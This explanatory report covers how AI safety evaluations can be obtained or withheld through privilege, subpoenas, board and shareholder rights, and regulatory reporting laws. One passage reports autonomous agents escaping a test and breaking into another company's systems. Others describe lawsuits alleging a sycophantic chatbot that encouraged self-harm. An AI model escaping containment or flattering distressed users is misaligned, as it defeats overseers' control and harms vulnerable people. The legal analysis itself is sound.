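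Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies each redaction.

None of this looks like a Kovel arrangement. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their conclusions. An opponent could quote that explanation against a later privilege claim, much as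 Optus's customers used its media release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this division between confidential and public findings standard. Auditors would see non-public material such as training processes, records of company decisions and the model's internals. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The public version would still state the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

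The proposal would give litigants a better idea of what to ask for. It might also leave the developer with a full report that served its board and executives, which a court would probably treat as a business record.

### Why a contract does not defeat a subpoena

A person suing a developer can ask it for documents directly, because the developer is a party to the case. To get them from an evaluator, the person needs a subpoena, a legal command to produce documents or testify. The developer or evaluator may object on three grounds other than privilege.

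A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who signed it and does not override a court order. These agreements commonly allow a party to disclose what the law requires, often after notifying the other party so that it can object.

A redaction right is narrower still, because it controls only what the evaluator publishes, and the unredacted text continues to exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based partly on a private version of that risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, while the private one called it "plausible" that AI was more than doubling it. A litigant could ask for the private version only in a case where the speed of Anthropic's research was relevant, so it would be of little use to someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice.

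A trade-secret claim has more force, because the judge weighs the harm from disclosure. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may cancel or narrow a subpoena that would expose a trade secret, or allow it on conditions if the party that served it shows a substantial need. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists secrets that developers have good reason to protect, including model weights, architecture, training methods, datasets and details of safeguards that could help people get around those safeguards. But a finding that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 60 of 2,000 conversations would not help a competitor build a better chatbot. A judge could order the developer to produce that finding and let it black out a description of how it trained the filter.

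If an evaluator's test questions leak, developers may train models on them, and the models' later scores will mean little. An evaluator that receives a subpoena therefore has its own reason to ask for restrictions on disclosure, even if it doesn't want to protect the developer.

A contract can still make evidence harder to get by determining who holds it. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, the plaintiffs wanted applicant data. A party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court found Workday lacked control because its contracts made the data its customers' property. Likewise, if an agreement leaves the transcripts of an AI evaluation with the evaluator, a plaintiff might have to subpoena the evaluator as well as asking the developer.

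Finding the right person to question may also be difficult. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) states that the organisation gives each unreleased model an animal codename, lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs, and bars staff from using non-public information to comment on developers. These rules prevent leaks but create no legal right to refuse a question under oath. A plaintiff can get past the codenames by requiring the developer to identify every outside evaluation of the model.

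Contracts reduce the available evidence most when they limit what an evaluator can examine, because a court cannot order anyone to produce findings that do not exist. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A litigant might obtain the redacted passages, but not findings on questions outside the agreed seven.

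### What a protective order changes

A judge who thinks a secret deserves protection will usually restrict who can see it instead of blocking its disclosure. A protective order often sorts documents into levels. The parties may read ordinary confidential documents, but only the opposing lawyers and approved experts may read the most sensitive ones. Either side can challenge a label it thinks is too restrictive, and the judge can punish anyone who violates the order.

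In copyright cases, judges have already ordered AI developers to produce confidential material under safeguards. When authors sued OpenAI in *Tremblay*, the court ordered it to produce a complete training dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court also sealed details such as the dataset's size and required a security protocol to prevent theft. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of training data in AI litigation* traces such protocols to the rules lawyers use for inspecting source code, which they have had to adapt because AI datasets are so large.

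Privacy concerns have not always prevented disclosure either. In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations in a set of copyright cases, with references to users anonymised. According to the National Law Review, she considered that anonymisation and protective orders could address those concerns.

An evaluation report should be easier to obtain than a dataset of that size. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* explains that a judge deciding whether a request is proportional weighs its burden against its benefit, and also considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake and the parties' resources. A finished report is a single file and costs almost nothing to copy. Running new tests on a withdrawn model costs much more, and a developer could reasonably object on that ground.

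A protective order helps plaintiffs but does little for anyone else. If a developer hands over a damaging evaluation under such an order and then settles, the public may never learn what the evaluator found.

### How often requests for AI evidence fail

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) is less encouraging than the copyright cases. It reviews litigation over AI and older automated systems and identifies ten recurring disputes over access to evidence. Five concern whether the requesting party needs the material, and five concern the producing party's reasons for limiting access, such as trade secrets, users' privacy and cost.

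The two kinds of argument can leave a plaintiff unable to get access. To get it, the plaintiff must show that the system probably contains a relevant flaw, but showing this may require the access itself. The researchers call the result the "privatization of proof".

The review mostly uses cases chosen to illustrate the arguments, so it can't show how often each argument succeeds. It also examines all 24 proceedings in which someone had contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

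That count is poor evidence of what would happen to a request for an AI safety evaluation. It covers one product, and the leading cases were prosecutions, in which defendants generally have narrower discovery rights than people suing a company. Source code is also more commercially sensitive than most test results.

In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the court refused access to TrueAllele's source code partly because published studies had already found the program reliable. A New Jersey court granted access in *State v. Pickett* in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies and taken part in the other. The defence could also cite an audit of a similar program, FST. The audit had found a design choice in FST's code that overstated the likelihood of guilt, which nobody could have found from the documentation. The auditors had seen the code only because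 an earlier court had ordered its disclosure.

An AI developer could use an external evaluation to make the *Chubbs* argument that the plaintiff does not need to test the model because a respected evaluator already has. This would be more persuasive than relying on the developer's own studies. But if the developer could redact the evaluation or block its conclusions, the plaintiff could respond as the defence did in *Pickett*. Relying on the evaluation in court would also put any privilege in it at risk.

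Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for these disputes that draws on relevance, proportionality and necessity. The nature of the claim would set a baseline for how much access the plaintiff needs, and one kind of access could substitute for another. For example, a plaintiff who cannot obtain the evaluator's report might get enough access to the model to repeat the evaluation.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest when such a substitution would work. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditor's number of queries, computing capacity and access to the model's internals. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than internal access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question.

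Both of those experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. If they do, a plaintiff's expert could run many conversations and count the harmful answers, but would have trouble proving that the model the developer supplied was the one that caused the harm.

### The Workday ruling on privileged AI tests

The court in the Workday case also ruled on whether a company can withhold AI test results as privileged. The ruling concerned internal tests, but it is directly relevant to evaluations that lawyers control.

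In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiffs wanted the data from Workday's tests of its software for bias. According to an earlier order from the Northern District of California, they argued that privilege covers communications about data but not the facts themselves. Workday replied that even the underlying data was its lawyers' work, because they had curated it. In that order, the court also denied one of the plaintiffs' requests simply because Workday said the data did not exist.

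Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found Workday's bias-test data privileged because the company's lawyers had curated it and used the results. She rejected the plaintiffs' objections that data scientists wrote the code and that regulation dictated how the tests worked. She also rejected their argument that Workday had waived any privilege by promoting its bias testing in public and showing some of the data to an outside auditor.

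The ruling is generous to Workday. Under *Upjohn*, underlying facts remain open to discovery, and the rate at which software rejects older applicants looks like a fact. The best defence of the ruling is that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal what they were worried about. But *Upjohn* also rests on the assumption that an opponent can find the facts elsewhere, and in the same order the court denied the plaintiffs the applicant data they could have used for their own test, leaving them to seek it from Workday's customers.

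A developer could cite the ruling to defend a privileged evaluation, but its position would often be weaker than Workday's. A test for hiring bias addresses a specific legal question under discrimination law, while a test of dangerous capabilities may not. An outside evaluator would also have to fall within *Kovel*, a requirement that did not apply to Workday's own staff. The ruling is a magistrate judge's order, so it does not bind other courts.

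### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Courts could soon face these questions in lawsuits over harm from chatbots. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco under the name *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. They blame a "sycophantic design" that pleases users instead of telling them what they need to hear, and claim that OpenAI released the product without adequate safety testing.

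*The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) summarises an article by Harshita Ganesh, who expects the main dispute to be over discovery. She predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records, messages about product plans, and documents on known risks. Austin's account, from May 2026, mentions no ruling on whether OpenAI must produce its safety tests or may withhold them as privileged.

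External evaluations would be clearly relevant to these claims, whether they warned of sycophancy or found no problem. Ganesh thinks companies with well-documented testing will be in a materially better position. OpenAI may therefore want to disclose some evaluations itself, but the plaintiffs will then argue that it cannot withhold others on the same subject.

OpenAI contends that ChatGPT is a service, and product liability law generally covers only products. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post. If a court dismissed the claims early on such grounds, the plaintiffs might get few documents or none. Because these cases are in state court, California's privilege rules apply, not the federal ones.

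*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states have also sued OpenAI, after an earlier suit by Florida, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Such a claim depends on comparing OpenAI's public statements with what it knew, so the states have a strong argument that unpublished evaluations are relevant.

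### The same test, ordered four ways

Suppose an evaluator holds 2,000 conversations with a chatbot while posing as a distressed teenager. The chatbot encourages self-harm in 60 of them. The evaluator saves the transcripts, writes a report and recommends a stricter filter, which the developer later installs. A teenager who used the chatbot dies, and the family sues in federal court.

The table shows what the family could probably obtain, depending on who ordered the test and why. The answers mostly extend data-breach rulings to AI.

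| Who ordered the test | Report | Transcripts | Testimony | Repairs | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team, before release | Yes | Yes, perhaps from the evaluator | Engineers and evaluator | Yes | Very |
| Lawyers, for the release decision | Probably, apart from legal advice | Probably | Engineers, and probably the evaluator | Yes | Not very, given the Workday ruling |
| Lawyers, for the family's lawsuit | Probably not | Probably not, unless the family cannot repeat the test | Engineers on the facts, but ordinarily not the evaluator | Yes | Fairly |
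| Both, on two tracks after the family sues | The safety team's, but probably not the lawyers' | The safety team's, but probably not the lawyers' | Engineers and the safety team's evaluator | Yes | Fairly, if the safety team's test is thorough |

When the safety team orders the test, the developer has almost no argument against disclosing the results. It can ask for a protective order, and it might object that the evaluator tested a different version from the one the teenager used. That objection would be strong if the developer had rebuilt the model in between, but weak if it had changed only the tone of the answers.

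Privilege is hardest to predict for a test that lawyers order for a release decision. Whether to release a product is a business decision, and the developer would probably have wanted the results even without legal advice. A developer that already faces similar lawsuits could say that it expected more, but it would have tested the model anyway, which is the same problem that defeated Capital One's claim. Its best argument would be that the lawyers needed the test to answer a specific question, such as whether the chatbot complied with a law on products for minors. Even if that argument failed, the lawyers' memo interpreting the results would probably stay privileged.

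Once a family has sued an AI developer, a test that the developer's lawyers order for its defence is close to the kind of material work product protection is meant to cover. The family would have trouble showing a substantial need for the lawyers' transcripts of the test unless the developer had deleted the model. The developer would lose most of this protection if it called the evaluator as an expert witness, because the family could then examine the basis for the evaluator's opinion.

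The family can learn about the new filter regardless of how the developer commissioned the test, because engineers' records of product changes are ordinary business documents. But if the developer installed the filter after the death, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the family from using that change to prove negligence or a defect. The rule does not apply to a filter installed before the death, or to a decision before the death not to install one.

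If the safety team and the lawyers commission separate evaluations, the family would get the safety team's count of 60 harmful conversations but not the lawyers' analysis of what it meant for the lawsuit. This holds only if the safety team's evaluation was good enough to act on. If its evaluator ran 50 short conversations and found nothing, while the lawyers' evaluator ran all 2,000, the developer would have had to rely on the lawyers' report to design the filter. A judge could then order the release of that report, as Judge Boasberg did with Clark Hill's.

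## What directors and shareholders can see

A company's privilege belongs to the company itself, so someone must exercise it on the company's behalf. Several large AI developers are organised under Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board manages its business or directs the people who do, so the board can claim the privilege or waive it. Directors read the company's legal advice as representatives of the client, so showing them an assessor's privileged report does not waive the privilege.

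Whether one director can insist on seeing advice that the rest of the board wants to withhold may depend on whom the court treats as the client. Weil, a law firm, writes that most American courts seem to treat the company as the only client. Delaware treats the directors as joint clients, who share a lawyer and cannot claim privilege against each other.

### A director shut out of a deal

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. In March 2013, his fellow directors prepared to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director. Days before the vote, the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. On March 29, the company sent him nearly 400 pages of documents for a board meeting the next day.

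Kalisman, a director, sued and demanded the law firms' files, and the company claimed privilege against him. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, largely sided with Kalisman. All directors are responsible for managing the company, so the company "cannot pick and choose" which of them see its legal advice. The other directors feared that Kalisman would misuse the files, but Laster wanted concrete evidence that he would. If Kalisman did misuse them, the company could sue him.

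A director can still lose this access in three ways. The directors may have agreed to limits in advance. The board may openly appoint a special committee, which can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice from the other directors. Or the director may be in such open conflict with the company that he can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers. Kalisman reached that point on March 30, when the committee considering the deal openly excluded him and the board approved the deal over his objection. Laster refused to choose an earlier date because the other directors had misled Kalisman.

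OpenAI's board used a special committee for the WilmerHale review. A similar committee could hire its own lawyers and an evaluator to investigate a safety incident, and could probably withhold the findings from the other directors while it worked. Laster left open how much such a committee must tell the rest of the board, and whether it can keep its work confidential after it finishes. The conflict exception seems less likely to apply to a director who merely votes against releasing a model, since tensions at Morgans had probably begun before the date Laster chose.

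Investors can benefit from this rule too. When a shareholder appoints a director as its representative, Delaware courts generally let the shareholder see what the director sees. McCarter & English's *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients* describes a company, FairXchange, that tried to make investment funds destroy privileged information they had received from their director. The court reaffirmed that the funds were joint clients. An AI developer that gives an investor a board seat may therefore also give that investor access to its privileged safety findings.

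### Why a board may get only a summary

These rules do not stop a company from giving every director an assessor's full report, but a cautious lawyer may advise against it. The judges in the Capital One case treated the wide circulation of the Mandiant report, which went to the board among others, as evidence that the bank wanted it for business purposes.

Showing a report to the board does not in itself endanger privilege, because a company can usually explain why its directors needed it. The reason still matters, since deciding whether to settle a lawsuit is a legal purpose, while setting next year's security budget is a business one. Boards often do both, so the lawyer may prefer to write the directors a memo about the legal risks or brief them orally.

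The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues show that lawyers often prefer oral reporting after a breach, but not how often directors receive a summary instead of the report. The evidence that this practice harms boards is therefore weaker than the evidence that lawyers follow it. The claim that the same happens at AI developers is an inference from those interviews.

A summary also makes it harder for directors to notice what the lawyer left out. Under *Kalisman*, a director who has doubts can ask for the original. The Delaware Code also entitles directors to examine corporate records for purposes reasonably related to their position, and a company that refuses has to prove the purpose is improper. These rights are strong, but a director can use them only if they know the report exists.

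### Blue Bell's ice cream

Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty to oversee the company, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, and then monitor it. Shareholders who sue for breach of this duty rarely win, because they must show that the directors either made no attempt to create such a system or created one and consciously failed to monitor it.

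In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. According to the complaint, the company received ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2014. Managers knew about the problem, but the minutes of that year's board meetings did not mention it. In September, a manager told the directors that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well". The company recalled all its products in April 2015, after an outbreak that killed three people.

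A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and an outside auditor, and managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made almost nothing but ice cream, and the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The court did not consider whether such a system would have worked well. In an earlier case, directors of a bank that had paid $50 million in fines escaped liability because they had put compliance procedures in place.

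Hiring an outside assessor is therefore not enough to protect directors if the findings never reach them. The court noted that Blue Bell's board had received some favourable information but had not received important reports that presented "a much different picture". A lawyer who gives directors a reassuring summary of a bad assessment could leave them in a similar position.

*Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (Haas, Sotto and colleagues, 2020) argues that the decision also matters for cybersecurity. The decision could apply to a company whose main product is an AI model, but perhaps not to every danger the model poses. The court referred to "central compliance risks", and the company in that case sold ice cream, which the law requires to be safe to eat. A chatbot's effect on children may raise a comparable legal issue. The directors' duty is less clear for a dangerous capability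 that no law requires the developer to test for or control.

### Minutes that protect directors and expose them

Directors need a record of their monitoring, but an opponent may later obtain it. In *Marchand*, a shareholder inspected the company's records before suing and used omissions from the minutes as evidence. If a law firm briefs a board orally and nobody records the briefing, the board may look as though it never heard about the risk.

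Board minutes can document the directors' monitoring without repeating the legal advice. They might record that the directors spent 50 minutes discussing an external evaluation with the company's lawyers and asked management to report on three unresolved problems by June. That record would be good evidence against a claim that the board had no reporting system.

A record that leaves out the lawyers' advice would be less useful against a claim that the directors knowingly ignored a warning, because that claim depends on what the lawyers told them. A detailed record would hurt directors who did nothing and help those who responded sensibly. But if the details were privileged, relying on them in court could waive the privilege.

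### Does privilege make briefings franker?

Supporters of privilege would answer that advisers tell directors more of the truth when outsiders cannot read the advice. Judges have long made a related argument. Briggs and Rose (2025), in *Jardine Strategic Limited v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd*, quote Lord Scott's view in a 2004 case that some clients would be less candid with their lawyers without guaranteed confidentiality. Scott conceded that "in very many cases" clients would tell their lawyers everything anyway. He based his view on legal experience and earlier rulings, not on data about how people behave.

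The argument for privilege is mainly about what clients tell lawyers, but in a board briefing the lawyer or assessor is informing the client. Privilege may still help, because it lets a lawyer write plainly that releasing a product would probably break the law. Few employees would put that in an ordinary business memo.

The argument is weaker for technical findings. Courts often refuse to treat an assessor's report as privileged, so the lawyer may keep it from the directors or make sure that nobody writes it. Managers also have other reasons to withhold bad news. At Blue Bell, they allegedly failed to pass on ordinary laboratory results, and sending those results to a lawyer might not have made them more forthcoming.

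A proper test of whether lawyers affect what directors learn from a risk assessment would compare the assessors' findings with what directors were told, both when a lawyer relayed the findings and when none did. Such a test would be difficult to conduct because companies have strong reasons not to show researchers the privileged briefings.

### What shareholders can inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue. A shareholder must make a written demand under oath and have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. The shareholder must also have a credible basis for suspicion, which is a low standard.

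Press reports can help shareholders establish the credible basis they need to demand a company's books and records. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* notes that in March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court considered when reporting based on confidential sources can meet that standard. Rosenello and Brown's *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence* adds that the court allowed judges, in exceptional circumstances, to consider evidence that emerged after the demand. A shareholder in an AI developer might start with a news story about employees who had objected to a model's release.

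The shareholder would now get fewer documents. Perkins Coie (2025) explains that courts used to allow inspection of emails if formal board records were not enough. In March 2025, the legislature limited most inspections to a fixed list of documents. The most important items for external assessments are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials a board received "in connection with actions taken".

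A shareholder who wants other records generally needs a compelling reason and must also offer "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard of proof, that the investigation cannot succeed without those particular records. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. The company may redact passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

Under these rules, shareholders' access to an assessor's report depends largely on whether the board received it. A report that directors received before voting to release a model is on the list, although the company could still claim privilege. If directors received it only for information and took no action, it arguably is not on the list. A report that stayed with the law firm and the safety team is subject to the harder test. This gives lawyers who want to keep a report from shareholders another reason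 to keep it from directors.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) suggests that the amendments reward companies that document their boards' work thoroughly. A later decision makes that incentive to keep good minutes look weaker. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a board had discussed a $12.3 billion takeover partly in closed sessions without separate minutes, and shareholders wanted emails and notes to fill the gaps. Mitchell, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, refused because the shareholders had not proved that such records existed and were essential. She did order the company to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed.

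The amendments leave ordinary discovery unchanged, so a shareholder whose lawsuit survives an early motion to dismiss can still demand emails. But to survive that motion, a shareholder who claims that directors ignored a risk needs detailed facts at the start, and those facts may be in emails the shareholder does not yet have.

### Privileged records and the Garner exception

Privilege may prevent a shareholder from seeing a document they would otherwise be entitled to inspect. Delaware recognizes an exception, called the Garner exception after a 1970 federal case. According to Mintz's *What Does Delaware's Wal-Mart Decision Mean for the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2014), shareholders who show good cause can obtain privileged material to prove that the people controlling a company breached their duties to it.

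The case for the exception is that directors control the company's privilege. Without the exception, directors accused of harming the company could use that privilege to hide the evidence from shareholders.

The Delaware Supreme Court formally adopted the exception in 2014. *Stockholder books and records demands* says that a pension fund asked to inspect Wal-Mart's records after the *New York Times* reported alleged bribery at its Mexican subsidiary. Bracewell's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules That Privileged Documents Must Be Produced To Shareholders* reports that the judges considered privileged documents about the company's internal investigation "necessary and essential" and unanimously allowed the fund to see them. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the exception applies even at the inspection stage, before any lawsuit over the alleged wrongdoing. It does not cover work product, which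 has its own test.

Shareholders could use the same argument to obtain a privileged safety evaluation that might show what an AI developer's directors knew. The 2025 amendments do not mention privilege, so the exception probably survives them. But if the board never received the evaluation, the shareholders would first have to meet the stricter test for records outside the list. The exception is for shareholders who claim that the company's leaders breached their duties, so people injured by the product cannot use it merely because they need the evidence.

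### The end of the English shareholder rule

Under England's former Shareholder Rule, shareholders in litigation against their company could see its privileged legal advice without showing good cause, unless the company had sought the advice for that dispute.

The rule ended with a case from Bermuda. In 2021, the Jardine Matheson group bought out the minority shareholders in one of its companies for $33 a share. Some thought the price too low and asked to see the legal advice the group had received when setting it. The Bermudian courts applied the English rule and ordered disclosure. In July 2025, the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, unanimously reversed them and directed courts in England and Wales to abandon the rule too.

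*The emperor has no clothes* (Harrison and Coad, 2025) summarises the judgment's main conclusion that a company needs privilege against its shareholders as much as against anyone else. The judgment also describes English privilege as absolute, so a court cannot set it aside in favour of a public interest that seems more important. That leaves little room for an exception like Delaware's, where a judge decides whether a shareholder has good cause to see privileged communications. English shareholders can still obtain communications that furthered a fraud or similar wrongdoing, but such wrongdoing is harder to prove than good cause.

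The decision concerned legal advice privilege, which in England does not normally cover an outside expert's report. A shareholder suing an English AI company over a failed safety evaluation could still argue that the evaluator's report was never privileged. But being a shareholder would no longer help them obtain the company's legal advice about the report.

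## What regulators can demand, and what privilege keeps from them

A regulator usually has more power to get information from a company than someone suing it. It can often demand documents, data and answers before any lawsuit begins, and some agencies can question employees under oath. Privilege still limits what a regulator can get, as it did for the tax authorities in *Upjohn*.

A regulator is therefore best placed to see an external assessment when the law requires the company to produce one. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI model can plan an attack on a power grid. Without such a law, the regulator can ask the engineers what the model did in testing, but only if it knows to ask. If the law requires the developer to report the results of its risk assessments, it has to report this finding even if its law firm ordered the test. LifeLabs lost its privilege claim in Ontario because it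 had a similar duty to account for the facts.

### Duties to report the results

California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a company releases a new model of that size, section 22757.12(c)(2) requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Section 22757.12(d) also requires it to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

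The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Privilege is not on that list, and although a developer could argue that it counts as "another law", privilege allows a client to withhold its communications without requiring it to. A developer whose law firm commissions a required assessment therefore probably still has to summarise the results, but it does not have to publish the lawyers' memo on what those results mean for its liability.

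The duty covers only assessments that the developer carries out under its own published safety framework. If the law firm orders an extra test outside the framework, the developer can argue that it need not mention the test. The duty is also limited to catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An evaluation of how often a chatbot encourages self-harm would therefore not count.

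California also does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law requires developers only to describe their approach to using third parties. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

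The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the state alleged that a summary was misleading, and the developer replied that its lawyers had approved the wording, it would be relying on their advice and could waive the privilege that protects that advice from disclosure.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is largely the same as California's law, and sections 1421(3)(b) and 1422(2) require nearly identical summaries. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, write that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a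 new state office make rules. That office might eventually ask for more than summaries.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to document the tests themselves. Article 55(1)(a) requires developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial testing. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI require the developer's technical file to include evaluation results and, where applicable, describe internal or external red-teaming. The Commission's AI Office can ask for this file, and Article 91 lets the Commission request any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley, as saying that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

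Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report includes any available reports from independent evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This exception could be large, since most known AI evaluations rely on contracts for confidentiality. But a developer cannot use a contract to refuse a request under Article 91, so the Commission can still ask for whatever the developer left out.

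### Laws under which disclosure waives nothing

Although most American courts have rejected selective waiver, legislatures have created the same protection for disclosures to particular regulators.

The broadest example is the banking statute 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which covers anything a person submits to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal or state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority as part of supervision. The person keeps any privilege against everyone except the agency that received the submission. The statute covers all four regulators that received Capital One's Mandiant report, but it could not have helped the bank's claim. It preserves only the protection a document already has, and the judges held that the report had never qualified as work product.

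Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination by automated systems, included a similar clause. Sections 6-1-1702(7) and 6-1-1703(9) of that version let the attorney general demand companies' documentation, including their impact assessments, and provided that handing it over would not waive attorney-client privilege or work product protection. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, so the clause is more useful as a model for drafting than as evidence of how companies respond. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no such clause. A developer there would have to argue that its disclosure waived nothing because the law compelled it.

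Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (6 U.S.C. 1504(d)(1)), a company does not waive privilege by giving the federal government "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures. An indicator might be the internet address an intruder used or the flaw the intruder exploited. An assessor's judgement that the company had neglected its defences would not normally qualify, so to keep the protection, the company would have to extract the technical details instead of sending the whole report.

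Congress let this Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it temporarily that November. A company therefore has to check that the Act is in force on the day it shares information. Information shared under the Act while it is in force stays protected after it expires.

### Assessors who may not claim privilege

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony through civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. A company that receives one may withhold privileged material, but it must list what it is withholding and why. Once the FTC settles a case, it can impose stricter terms.

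The FTC's data-security orders, such as its 2021 order against the video-call company Zoom, often require the company to undergo an independent assessment every two years. The assessor must keep all documents relevant to the assessment for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request. The assessor may not withhold anything by claiming attorney-client privilege, work product protection, trade secrecy or confidentiality. This is the most direct way around privilege, and it works because the company agreed to it in the settlement.

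The clause applies only to companies that have already been in trouble, and only to the assessment the order requires. The company can still have its lawyers commission another one. An assessor who knows that the FTC may read every note may also write less candidly. Access does not guarantee a good assessment either. In 2017, when Facebook was under an earlier FTC order, its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that the company's privacy controls were effective. The assessment covered a period that included 2015, when Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

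No order of this kind is publicly known to cover a leading AI developer's safety evaluations, but the FTC has begun to investigate. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that in October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, asking about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to compel executives to testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, name METR as part of the investigation. METR's confidentiality agreements would not excuse it from answering a demand, and a developer would struggle to claim privilege over an evaluation that METR designed and ran for the public's benefit.

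### Secrecy after the regulator has the report

Other rules let the regulator read the findings but stop it from passing them on. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* extends this duty to the independent experts the Commission appoints.

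In the United States, the main risk is a public-records request. Section 22757.13(f) of the California law exempts incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use from such requests. Section 1422(6) of New York's law is meant to do the same, but it refers to assessments submitted under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting slip, but a journalist could use it to argue that the summaries are public.

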